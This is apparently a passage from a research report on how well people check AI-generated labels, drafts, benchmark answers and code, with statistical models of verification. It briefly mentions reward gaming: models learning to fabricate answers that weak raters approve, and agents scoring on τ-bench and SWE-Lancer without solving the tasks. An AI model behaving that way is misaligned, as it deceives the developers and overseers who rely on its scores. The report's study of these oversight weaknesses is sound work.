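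The increase can also hide the labels on which a model and people disagree most. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who saw 0.20 would suspect that GPT-4 was interpreting the label differently from the annotators, but would probably not investigate a score of 0.76. By contrast, the score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 with either reference.

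Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, tied for second with "Getting back to normal". The two counts could lead a health department to different conclusions about how to encourage vaccination, even though people had reviewed every label in both cases.

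### Whether expertise protects

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence because they know little about the subject and have no stake in the result. Experts should have firmer views. In *The LLM Effect*, an early study of whether AI suggestions influence experts, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four international policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without.

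Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. Agreement was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts, but the gap varied from 0.09 to 0.48. On each transcript, different experts worked with and without suggestions, so some of the variation must reflect differences between people.

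The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The faster rate is close to ordinary reading speed, so they had little time to check each paragraph against a list of 20 topics.

Akter and colleagues used a similar design the following year. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to sections of improvement plans written by school principals in Missouri. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 55% without suggestions and 73% with them. A warning to be sceptical of the suggestions made little difference (71%). The analysts also agreed more with each other, with kappa rising from 0.57 to 0.71. Unlike Choi and colleagues, Akter and colleagues found no significant time saving when analysts drew up a list of topics.

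Both studies scored the model against the experts' labels. Their F1 figures in the table are calculated from the average precision and recall they reported.

| Experiment | Annotators | Model's F1 against unaided labels | Model's F1 against reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues | Four policy experts | about 0.50 | about 0.75 |
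| Akter and colleagues | Six education analysts | about 0.61 | about 0.76 |

The scores also rose among experts, though by less than among crowdworkers. But the studies used different tasks, texts and codebooks, and the two expert studies involved only ten people. To find out how much expertise limits the increase, researchers would need to have experts and crowdworkers label the same items.

In one result that appears to contradict the others, Akter and colleagues found that analysts assigned each topic about as often with suggestions as without, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that the analysts did not rely on the AI too much, but the test could have missed fairly large changes. For "Academic Assessments", which unaided analysts assigned to about 20% of sections, the estimated change was one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about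 −12 to +14. GPT-4 alone also assigned the topics about as often as the analysts did, so following its suggestions could have changed which sections received a topic without changing the totals much.

Experts who saw suggestions were also less likely to add something new. Before assigning topics, the policy experts had to list them. The two who worked alone produced a combined list of 27 topics, while the two who started from GPT-4's list produced 12, mostly by grouping or removing its topics instead of adding their own. The final list of 20 topics that all four experts agreed on included five that GPT-4 had missed, such as "Policing & Surveillance". In the education study, the two analysts without suggestions listed 15 topics, the two with suggestions listed 8, and the two with both suggestions and a warning to be sceptical of them listed 11. These groups are very small, and a longer list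 is not always better, but the results suggest that reviewing a list encourages people to judge its items and gives them less reason to look for missing ones.

In a third study, *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label social media comments about the housing market, first without help and then by correcting a model's labels. The annotators agreed much more in the second round and used the labels in different proportions. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which suggests that the comments themselves were not the reason. Practice could also have raised agreement, because the round with suggestions always came second.

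### When the suggestion may be better

None of these results proves that the reviewed labels were worse, since unaided labels on subjective tasks are often poor. Schroeder and colleagues found low to medium agreement between crowdworkers before the main experiment, and someone working through 20 possible labels can easily overlook one that fits. A suggestion might remind the annotator of that label, or show a beginner how to apply the codebook. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, possibly because both models applied the codebook more consistently than the crowd did.

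The two models might just as easily share a misunderstanding. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two leading models were more closely related to each other than to people's errors. The fact that people accepted a suggestion also doesn't show that it was better, because people in earlier experiments accepted many answers known to be wrong. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that researchers who use assisted labels need to be confident that the model's interpretation is more correct than the annotators' own, which is hard to establish for subjective labels.

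It can also vary by task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found too little agreement for either human or machine labels to be reliable training data. It recommends checking whether a model does better than trained non-experts on every new task.

A suitable experiment would need a better standard than the unaided crowd's labels. Experts on the codebook could label a random sample of items without seeing any suggestions, then discuss their disagreements. For the New York conversations, the obvious experts are the community workers who wrote the codebook and labelled excerpts with it. Where several labels are defensible, the experts could judge whether each proposed label is acceptable, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. They could also mark the words that support each label, so that others could examine their reasons.

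The experimenter would then assign annotators at random to one of three groups. The first would see no suggestions, and the second would see the model's real ones. The third would see the model's suggestions after the experimenter had removed some labels that the experts accepted and added some that the experts rejected. If the second group's labels were closer to the experts' labels than the first group's were, the suggestions would have improved the data. The third group's labels would show whether annotators were judging the suggestions or deferring to them. Annotators who reviewed closely would reject most of the added labels and restore many of the missing ones, while those who deferred would do neither.

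Scoring the model against the experts' labels would also be fairer. In the worked example, annotators accepted eight suggestions that the unaided group had not chosen. Suppose the experts agree with the unaided group's ten choices. If they also accept all eight suggestions, the model's F1 is 0.79, and the unaided labels underestimated it. If they accept none, it is 0.47. If they accept four, it is about 0.65, so both earlier scores were wrong.

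## Audits of labelling pipelines

Experimenters can measure how well reviewers detect errors because they know the right answers. In a working pipeline nobody knows them, so an auditor must have more careful people relabel a sample of the finished items. The US National Center for Health Statistics did this in the 1970s with the codes its staff assigned to causes of death, and researchers have since done it with the official answers to AI benchmarks.

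### Death certificates

The Center received almost two million death records a year, and about 26 coders turned the conditions doctors had written on them into numerical codes. Harris and French explain in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (1980) that the coders who verified the 1973 records could see the codes already entered. The Center paid cash awards for above-average volumes of work, and hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers. Verifiers also had to retype any record they changed, but not those they accepted. Decades later, Beck and colleagues tested the effect of similar extra work and found that participants who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions.

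For the 1974 records, the Center used its independent three-coder check, which took the majority code as correct. Two more coders coded 10% of each lot of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, and a computer compared their codes with the original ones. If the original coder's error rate was above 5%, another coder redid the whole lot. The measured error rate rose from 2.5% for 1973 to 3.2% for 1974, although the staff and instructions were virtually the same. The most likely explanation is that the earlier check missed more errors.

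Harris and French tested this directly on 8,973 certificates, carrying about 27,700 codes, from 30 of the 1974 lots. A dependent verifier checked the original codes, and an expert coded the same certificates without seeing anyone else's work. Harris and French treated the expert's codes, adjusted for the expert's own mistakes, as the best estimate of the truth. A different expert adjudicated a two-coder check.

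| Method of checking | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Independent expert (best estimate of the truth) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority answer | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an adjudicator for disagreements | 3.05% |

The dependent verifiers initially reported an error rate of 4.24%, which was almost exactly right only because their mistakes happened to nearly cancel out. They found 811 of the 1,180 errors and missed 369 (31%), but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. An auditor who looked only at the total would have thought them almost perfect. Harris and French reduced the estimate to 3.67% because the study's rules had made verifiers report some ambiguous codes that they would normally have let pass.

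These verifiers were among the better coders, knew that someone would review their work, and had no production targets. In everyday conditions they would probably have missed more errors. Harris and French cite earlier studies in which dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how hard the coding was. Harris also reports rates of up to 70%, from research at the Census Bureau and the Center. In those studies verifiers rarely changed a correct code to a wrong one, so the 357 false alarms were unusual. These verifiers may have tried hard to find mistakes because they knew they were part of a special project.

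The two-coder check gave the lowest estimate because its adjudicator looked only at the 2,055 of 27,952 codes on which the coders disagreed, and so missed any case where both made the same mistake. The Center still adopted a two-coder check in 1982. Harris argued that it would measure quality about as well as three coders did. Together with smaller samples, it cut the resources used to measure quality by 75%.

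Majority voting can also overrule a correct code, even among good coders. When two good coders outvoted a third, the expert agreed only with the outvoted coder in 16% of cases. The experts were also fallible. The two disagreed with each other on 2.2% of codes, about half the error rate they were there to measure.

### How shallow checking disables a quality gate

The Center also used verification to decide whether to accept a batch of work. In acceptance sampling, a verifier checks a random sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough errors. In one of Harris's examples, the verifier checks 90 codes and accepts the batch if at most seven are wrong.

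Suppose that a share *q* of the codes are wrong and the verifier finds a share *s* of the errors. Each code in the sample then has a probability of *sq* of counting as an error. If errors are independent and the verifier raises no false alarms, the number found, *X*, follows a binomial distribution:

P(*X* ≤ 7) = Σ C(90, *x*)(*sq*)^*x* (1 − *sq*)^(90 − *x*), summed from *x* = 0 to 7

Here C(90, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* codes from 90. With a true error rate of 14%, the sample contains 12.6 errors on average, so a perfect verifier will usually find more than seven. A verifier who misses half of them finds 6.3 on average, which is below the limit.

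| Share of errors found | Average number found | Chance of accepting the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.6 | 5% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 71% |
| 30% | 3.8 | 96% |
| 20% | 2.5 | more than 99% |

When the verifier detects 50% of errors, the recorded error rate is about 7%, half the true figure. The gate still rejects 29% of these bad batches, so a manager can see it working. The paperwork looks sound in every row because the verifier has checked 90 codes, recorded some errors and applied the limit.

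Harris shows that a verifier who misses half the errors accepts nearly the same share of batches as a perfect verifier when the true error rate is 4% or less. The weakness therefore stays hidden while the work is good and matters only when the work gets worse, which is when the Center needs verification to reject bad batches.

A manager who knew that verifiers missed half the errors could lower the limit from seven to two. A batch with a 14% error rate would then pass only about 4% of the time. But a batch with an acceptable error rate of 4% would pass 73% of the time, compared with 97% under a perfect verifier and the original limit. The stricter limit would protect users but would mean redoing more than a quarter of the good batches.

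### The answers to Humanity's Last Exam

Errors in AI benchmarks can come from the same kind of incomplete checking. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for the leading AI models of the time. Specialists submitted each question with an official answer and a rationale explaining it. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers chose this limit openly, but anyone who uses the benchmark to score a model treats the official answers as correct.

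The organisers' method of selecting questions made it more important to check the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) traces the errors to the rule that a question could enter only if leading models failed it. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong official answers that no model matches. If models solve half of the 900 sound questions, 550 questions survive and 18% of them have wrong answers. If models solve 80% of the sound questions, only 280 survive and 36% have wrong answers. The surviving questions therefore need closer review when the models used as a filter are better.

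FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and independent experts. According to Ríos, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

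Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% overall. They measured disagreement among experts, while FutureHouse measured conflict with published papers, so the two figures need not match. Both groups also had an interest in the outcome, since FutureHouse built the agent it used in the audit, and Phan and colleagues made the benchmark.

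*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger re-check from Alibaba. The researchers passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. For each faulty question that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts then chose between them or combined them. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, where experts can usually settle what is correct.

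Many of the repairs changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. In the published scores for five of the seven models with full results, the gain on all text-only questions was about 26% of the gain on questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, this suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect scoring.

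The table shows the scores of four models from late 2025 and early 2026. "Repaired" refers to text-only questions whose wording or answer was changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
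| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The models kept the same order on the full set, but the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first.

These gains are weaker evidence of correct repairs than they seem. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times to help judge whether the official answer was right, and models could also suggest repairs. If wrong model answers sometimes swayed the experts, scores would rise even though those repairs were wrong. Zhai and colleagues point out that the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely after the repairs, but this could also happen if the experts had adopted the models' mistakes. Having experts re-answer a sample of questions without seeing the official answers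 or the models' would help settle whether the repairs were correct. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the other models, so the scores show no sign that the repairs favoured it.

One repair depended on how the question was interpreted. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share the second model should accept if the two are identical. The original answer was slightly less than all, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to all, which is correct in theory, but someone who read the question as being about real hardware could defend the original answer.

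### How long raters have

Companies also pay many people to judge AI answers, often under time limits. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report on contractors who, without specific expertise, assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Documents that Bloomberg saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. In Lijo's model, with its illustrative search time of five minutes, a rater would find 45% of errors within three minutes.

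Workers have continued to complain about these conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems. According to Futurism's summary of a 2025 Guardian investigation, US raters of Google's AI earned $16 to $21 an hour through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker described imagining a person newly diagnosed with bladder cancer searching for the text the worker was editing.

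A time limit can also change who does the difficult tasks. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing paid AI training work after a career in government. The software timed every task, calculated performance from those times, and reassigned any task that went over the limit. Salomons calls this "a crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy. This rule takes hard items away from people who check them slowly and passes them on until someone finishes quickly enough. Salomons saw only a small part of one project, so the account can't show how common such rules are. But the Center for Health Statistics had created a similar incentive when it paid coders for volume.

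### When raters use AI themselves

Raters under time pressure may also get an AI to do the work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that people rating answers for OpenAI had cheated by using AI. It is unclear how many raters do this, since rule-breakers have a reason to hide it.

An auditor could estimate the share of answers copied from a model by measuring how often raters agree with the model they are likely to have used. Suppose raters working under observation agree with the model 60% of the time, and raters who copy it agree 100% of the time. If the whole workforce agrees with it 72% of the time, the estimated share is (72 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 30%. This works only if the auditor has guessed the right model and the observed raters are otherwise like the rest. Raters who are better than the observed group would also agree more often with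 an accurate model, even without copying it.

Covert use of a model particularly damages independent verification. Suppose three people label the same yes-or-no items, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong 2.8% of the time. If two of them secretly copy a model that is also wrong 10% of the time, they always outvote the third person, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Yet all three now agree on 82% of items instead of 73%. A manager who saw the higher agreement might conclude that the labels had improved. Agreement also rose in the experiments where annotators saw suggestions openly.

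### What wrong labels do downstream

Some labelling errors have little effect on the statistics that use the labels. The Center's coders recorded every condition on a death certificate, but most statistics used only the underlying cause of death. The error rate was 4.27% for individual conditions, 2.21% for the underlying cause, and 1.78% when Harris and French grouped the causes into 281 broader categories. Many errors were in conditions that did not determine the underlying cause, or in details that the grouping removed.

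Errors matter more when the category is rare. Suppose 1% of posts are abusive, and reviewers approve an AI's false alarms on 2% of the others. If they also catch every abusive post, the data will show about 3% abuse, three times the true rate. Harris and French made a similar point about uncommon causes of death, where a few miscoded certificates can change the total by a large percentage.

On a benchmark, wrong reference labels limit the score that an accurate model can reach. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%. More generally, let *a* be a model's accuracy on questions with correct official answers, *e* the share of official answers that are wrong, and *m* how often the model gives those same wrong answers. Its score is

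(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Suppose 15% of a test's official answers are wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and never repeats the wrong official answers scores 68%, while a model that is right 78% of the time but repeats a fifth of them scores 69.3% and ranks higher. The less accurate model is most likely to rank higher when the official answers came from people who reviewed its suggestions.

If developers train on reviewed labels, mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose each new model copies every error that survived review of the previous model's labels, and adds new errors on 2% of items. If reviewers find 90% of errors each time and never change a correct label, the error rate settles at 0.02/0.9, or 2.2%. If they find 20%, it rises over successive models towards 0.02/0.2, or 10%. Real models also learn from other data, which may correct some errors, but the errors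 that survive several rounds are likely to be the ones reviewers find hardest to see, so the detection rate could fall over time. Random mistakes by human labellers do less damage because they form no pattern for the model to learn.

Superficial ratings can also reward answers that only look right. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and can either admit it or make up something plausible. If raters approve half of the admissions but catch only 20% of the made-up answers, making things up earns approval 80% of the time, and training on those ratings encourages it. If raters catch 90% of the made-up answers, the approval rate drops to 10% and training discourages it. According to Futurism, Google told the Guardian that its raters' work helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". In that case, superficial ratings would mislead Google about the quality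 of its answers without directly training a model to give worse ones.

Automated scoring has the same weakness when nobody checks it closely. A comment below *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post about FutureHouse's audit, quotes a July 2025 paper on benchmarks for AI agents. The paper found that one benchmark, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes, and that agents could get full marks on another, SWE-Lancer, without solving the tasks. A model trained against such scores could learn to give empty responses or look for the answer file instead of solving the tasks.

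### Correcting estimates with a closely checked sample

Checking every label closely is often too expensive, but checking a small sample closely can be enough to correct an estimate made from many cheap labels. Statisticians have worked on such designs since at least 1970. A recent version, prediction-powered inference, combines many machine labels with a smaller set of careful human labels.

Suppose an AI labels 10,000 chatbot answers and classes 12% as harmful. People then closely check a random sample of 500 other answers that the AI has also labelled. They find 25 harmful answers that it missed and 10 harmless ones that it wrongly classed as harmful. The AI's count for the sample is therefore 15 too low, or 3% of the 500, and the corrected estimate for all the answers is

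12% + (25 − 10)/500 = 15%

Combining the AI's labels with the 500 human labels gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12.6% to 17.4%, compared with about 11.9% to 18.1% from the human labels alone. Getting the narrower interval without the AI would take about 860 human labels. Using the AI saves more human labels when it makes fewer mistakes, because there is less to correct.

The sample has to include answers the AI did not flag. If people checked only the 12% it classed as harmful, they would remove the false alarms but find none of the missed cases, and the estimate would fall to 10%. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1983 showing that such selective checking biases the result unless the analysis accounts for it.

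Ham and colleagues use software to choose which items a person should review. Their method tests whether a rate, such as the share of unsafe answers, is at an acceptable level or a specified higher one. After each item, it updates how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough. For each item, it can use the AI's label alone, ask a person directly, or get the AI's label first and then ask a person. In simulations with varying prices for human review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. If the AI's error rate is unknown, the method first needs a pilot sample labelled by both the AI and people.

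The Center for Health Statistics had tried a simpler plan that also stopped early. Harris reports that the plan could have cut one sample from 500 codes to an average of 61. But errors tended to cluster within a batch, so a verifier who checked the records in order and stopped early could misjudge the batch. The Center solved this by spreading each stage of the sample across the whole batch. It then looked for other options because stopping efficiently required dependent verification. Ham and colleagues' method avoids the clustering problem only if its items are a representative sample.

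All these corrections depend on how well people check the labels. Ham and colleagues assume that a person's label is always correct. In the example of the 500 answers, suppose the checkers see the AI's labels and catch only 8 of the 25 missed cases and 3 of the 10 false alarms. They then detect 31% of the errors, close to the lowest rate Harris reports for dependent verifiers. The corrected estimate becomes 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.6% to 14.4%. The interval is narrower than before because the checkers recorded fewer disagreements, and it no longer contains the true rate of 15%.

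Even with perfect checking, the correction fixes only the estimate of the overall rate. It shows that about 15% of the answers are harmful but does not identify the ones the AI missed, so a developer who trains on the 10,000 labels still trains on the mistakes. The corrected rate may also be wrong for subgroups. If the AI misses most of the harmful answers in one language, a correction based on all languages will underestimate the rate in that language, and a sample of 500 may contain too few answers in that language to reveal the problem. When the developer replaces the AI with a new version, the errors change, so someone has to check a new sample.

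## Work records and surveys of everyday checking

Few organisations closely check a sample of the work their reviewers have approved, but most have software that automatically keeps records such as the AI's draft, the final version, the time between the two and any comments. These records come from ordinary work rather than the artificial tasks used in many experiments. But they rarely include the right answers, so few edits or a low rejection rate may mean either that the drafts were good or that the review was careless.

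### Replies to patients

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent over 16 weeks in 2024. For each message, the clinician saw a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. The software required clinicians to open a draft before sending it.

Clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept almost none of its wording. They kept a substantial part of the draft in only 227 replies, a quarter of the total. They changed little in these replies, where the median word overlap was 86%.

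The replies started from drafts took a median of 153 seconds from opening the message to sending the answer, compared with 157 seconds for replies started from a blank page. With a draft, clinicians spent about 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more before they began. A typical draft had about 50 words, which takes roughly 15 seconds to read, so the extra time would leave little time to look anything up in the patient's record, though some clinicians may have done that while editing. Clinicians also chose which messages to answer from a draft, perhaps the easier ones, so the comparison is not a fair test of how much time drafts save.

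Nobody independently audited the replies for errors, but Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of safe use. The records support only the weaker conclusion that clinicians were willing to discard drafts they disliked. They do not show whether clinicians noticed wrong advice in the drafts they kept.

Other hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. But in the patient message simulation, many physicians sent faulty drafts unedited.

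### Visit notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor will sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

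The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found no problem in 68% of them, but 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Far more drafts were free of problems than were left unedited, so the unedited notes may all have been fine as they were. But if unedited notes had problems as often as the others, about 5% of all notes entered the medical record with a problem that the physician would have reported if asked.

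The pilot had no independent audit, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth. Each physician rated drafts of their own visits, usually a few hours later, and nobody compared the notes with recordings. The raters may have missed errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of drafts and another in which 26.3% of key clinical details were missing or wrong. Differences in software and in how errors were defined may explain some of the gap.

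Editing also depends on the clinician's habits. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed their drafts. Twenty-eight rewrote them heavily, while four left them almost untouched. These patterns did not differ significantly between specialties, so specialty probably does not explain them. A manager worried about superficial review might start with those four, but would still have to check whether their drafts contained errors.

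A fall in editing over time is also ambiguous. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI, and from 1.27 to 1.23 among those who did not use it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper interprets the fall among AI users as a sign that AI did not harm the documentation. But revisions would also fall if reviewers grew used to the AI and read less carefully, so even a larger fall would not have established this.

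*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which came from a test in which six physicians wrote up the same cases, not from routine work. The audit found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. That is a detection rate of 83%, but with only six physicians and one error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

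For the cases where the AI had left out details, the auditors also looked at notes that physicians had written without AI. Physicians had left out the same details in 21 of these 36 notes, which suggests that many of the details were unimportant.

### Why edits are a poor count of errors

Clinicians often change clinical content when they edit AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% involved tone or expressions of certainty. Guo and colleagues chose only notes with edits and did not audit them for remaining errors, so their results don't show what clinicians missed.

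Some of these edits corrected mistakes, such as changing a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others added detail, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Clinicians often know things that the AI could not have heard. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse edits from 30,000 consultations and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support. The researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells an AI scribe and may prefer to attribute edits to missing information instead of faulty drafts.

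Developers who use edited notes as training data need to separate these additions from corrections. When a clinician adds a test result that the AI never saw, a model trained on the final note may learn to make up test results. In an experiment by Jeong and colleagues with hospital summaries and simulated edits, models trained on all the edits matched clinicians' summaries better but produced more unsupported content. Filtering out unsupported edits and personal preferences kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

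An edit can also make a note worse, so a high edit rate does not guarantee better notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched AI drafts and final notes for 251 potentially stigmatising terms. About 21% of draft sections contained at least one, and clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. Some of these additions may have been appropriate, because searching for listed terms does not take context into account.

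The amount of editing also depends on who might read the note later. In interviews reported in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk said they put more effort into correcting and rewriting. Two clinicians with equally good drafts could therefore have very different edit rates.

### Code review under pressure

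Software companies keep unusually complete records of review. A developer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI.

By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. About 90% of the pull requests were by then AI-written, according to the company's own labels. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

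| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human review but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated review made up for much of this, as its coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Less careful reading under the heavier workload is a plausible explanation, though an approval without comment is not necessarily careless.

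The reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as the others, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The overall decline in human review therefore seems to result more from volume than from special trust in AI. Another analysis, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), covered 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

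To assess the company's code, He et al. counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, and looked for bug fixes soon after AI-written code was merged. The share of reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As He et al. say, this is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But nobody independently audited the code for defects, and these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

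Stable quality would not show that review was as good as before, either. Suppose that 10% of pull requests used to be faulty and reviewers caught half of them, leaving 5%. If AI reduced the faulty share to 6.7% and reviewers caught only a quarter, 5% would still be faulty after review. The revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers were half as likely to catch a fault.

Open-source projects show a different pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Sixty-one percent received no review, and AI alone reviewed most of the rest. The difference in review between AI-written and human-written pull requests largely disappears in projects that had both. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for those projects.

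| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 41% | 35% |
| Review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing about the same share of AI-written and human-written pull requests, but their comments differed. About 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so counting them does not measure how closely anyone read the code. Duma and colleagues did not audit the code for defects.

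### The burden of verification

Close review takes effort that these records capture poorly. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls this effort the burden of verification. People usually know when something they are writing themselves is finished, but it is much less clear when to stop checking an AI's draft, because the checker does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. The theory of optimal checking time provides a rule for when to stop, but applying it requires knowing how often the AI is wrong.

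A reviewer who finds an error also has to correct it and check again. Finding nothing can be discouraging too, because the reviewer has spent time without visible progress. Feigh connects the problem to what the engineer David Woods called a double bind in 1985, in which the machine does much of the work but the person remains responsible for the result.

Checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. *For the record* reports that AI scribes drafted a note on a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, while clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a randomised trial cited by Feigh, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed they had been faster. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), the delay came largely from prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so checking accounts for only part of the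 19%. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and the company that He and colleagues studied later saw large gains in output.

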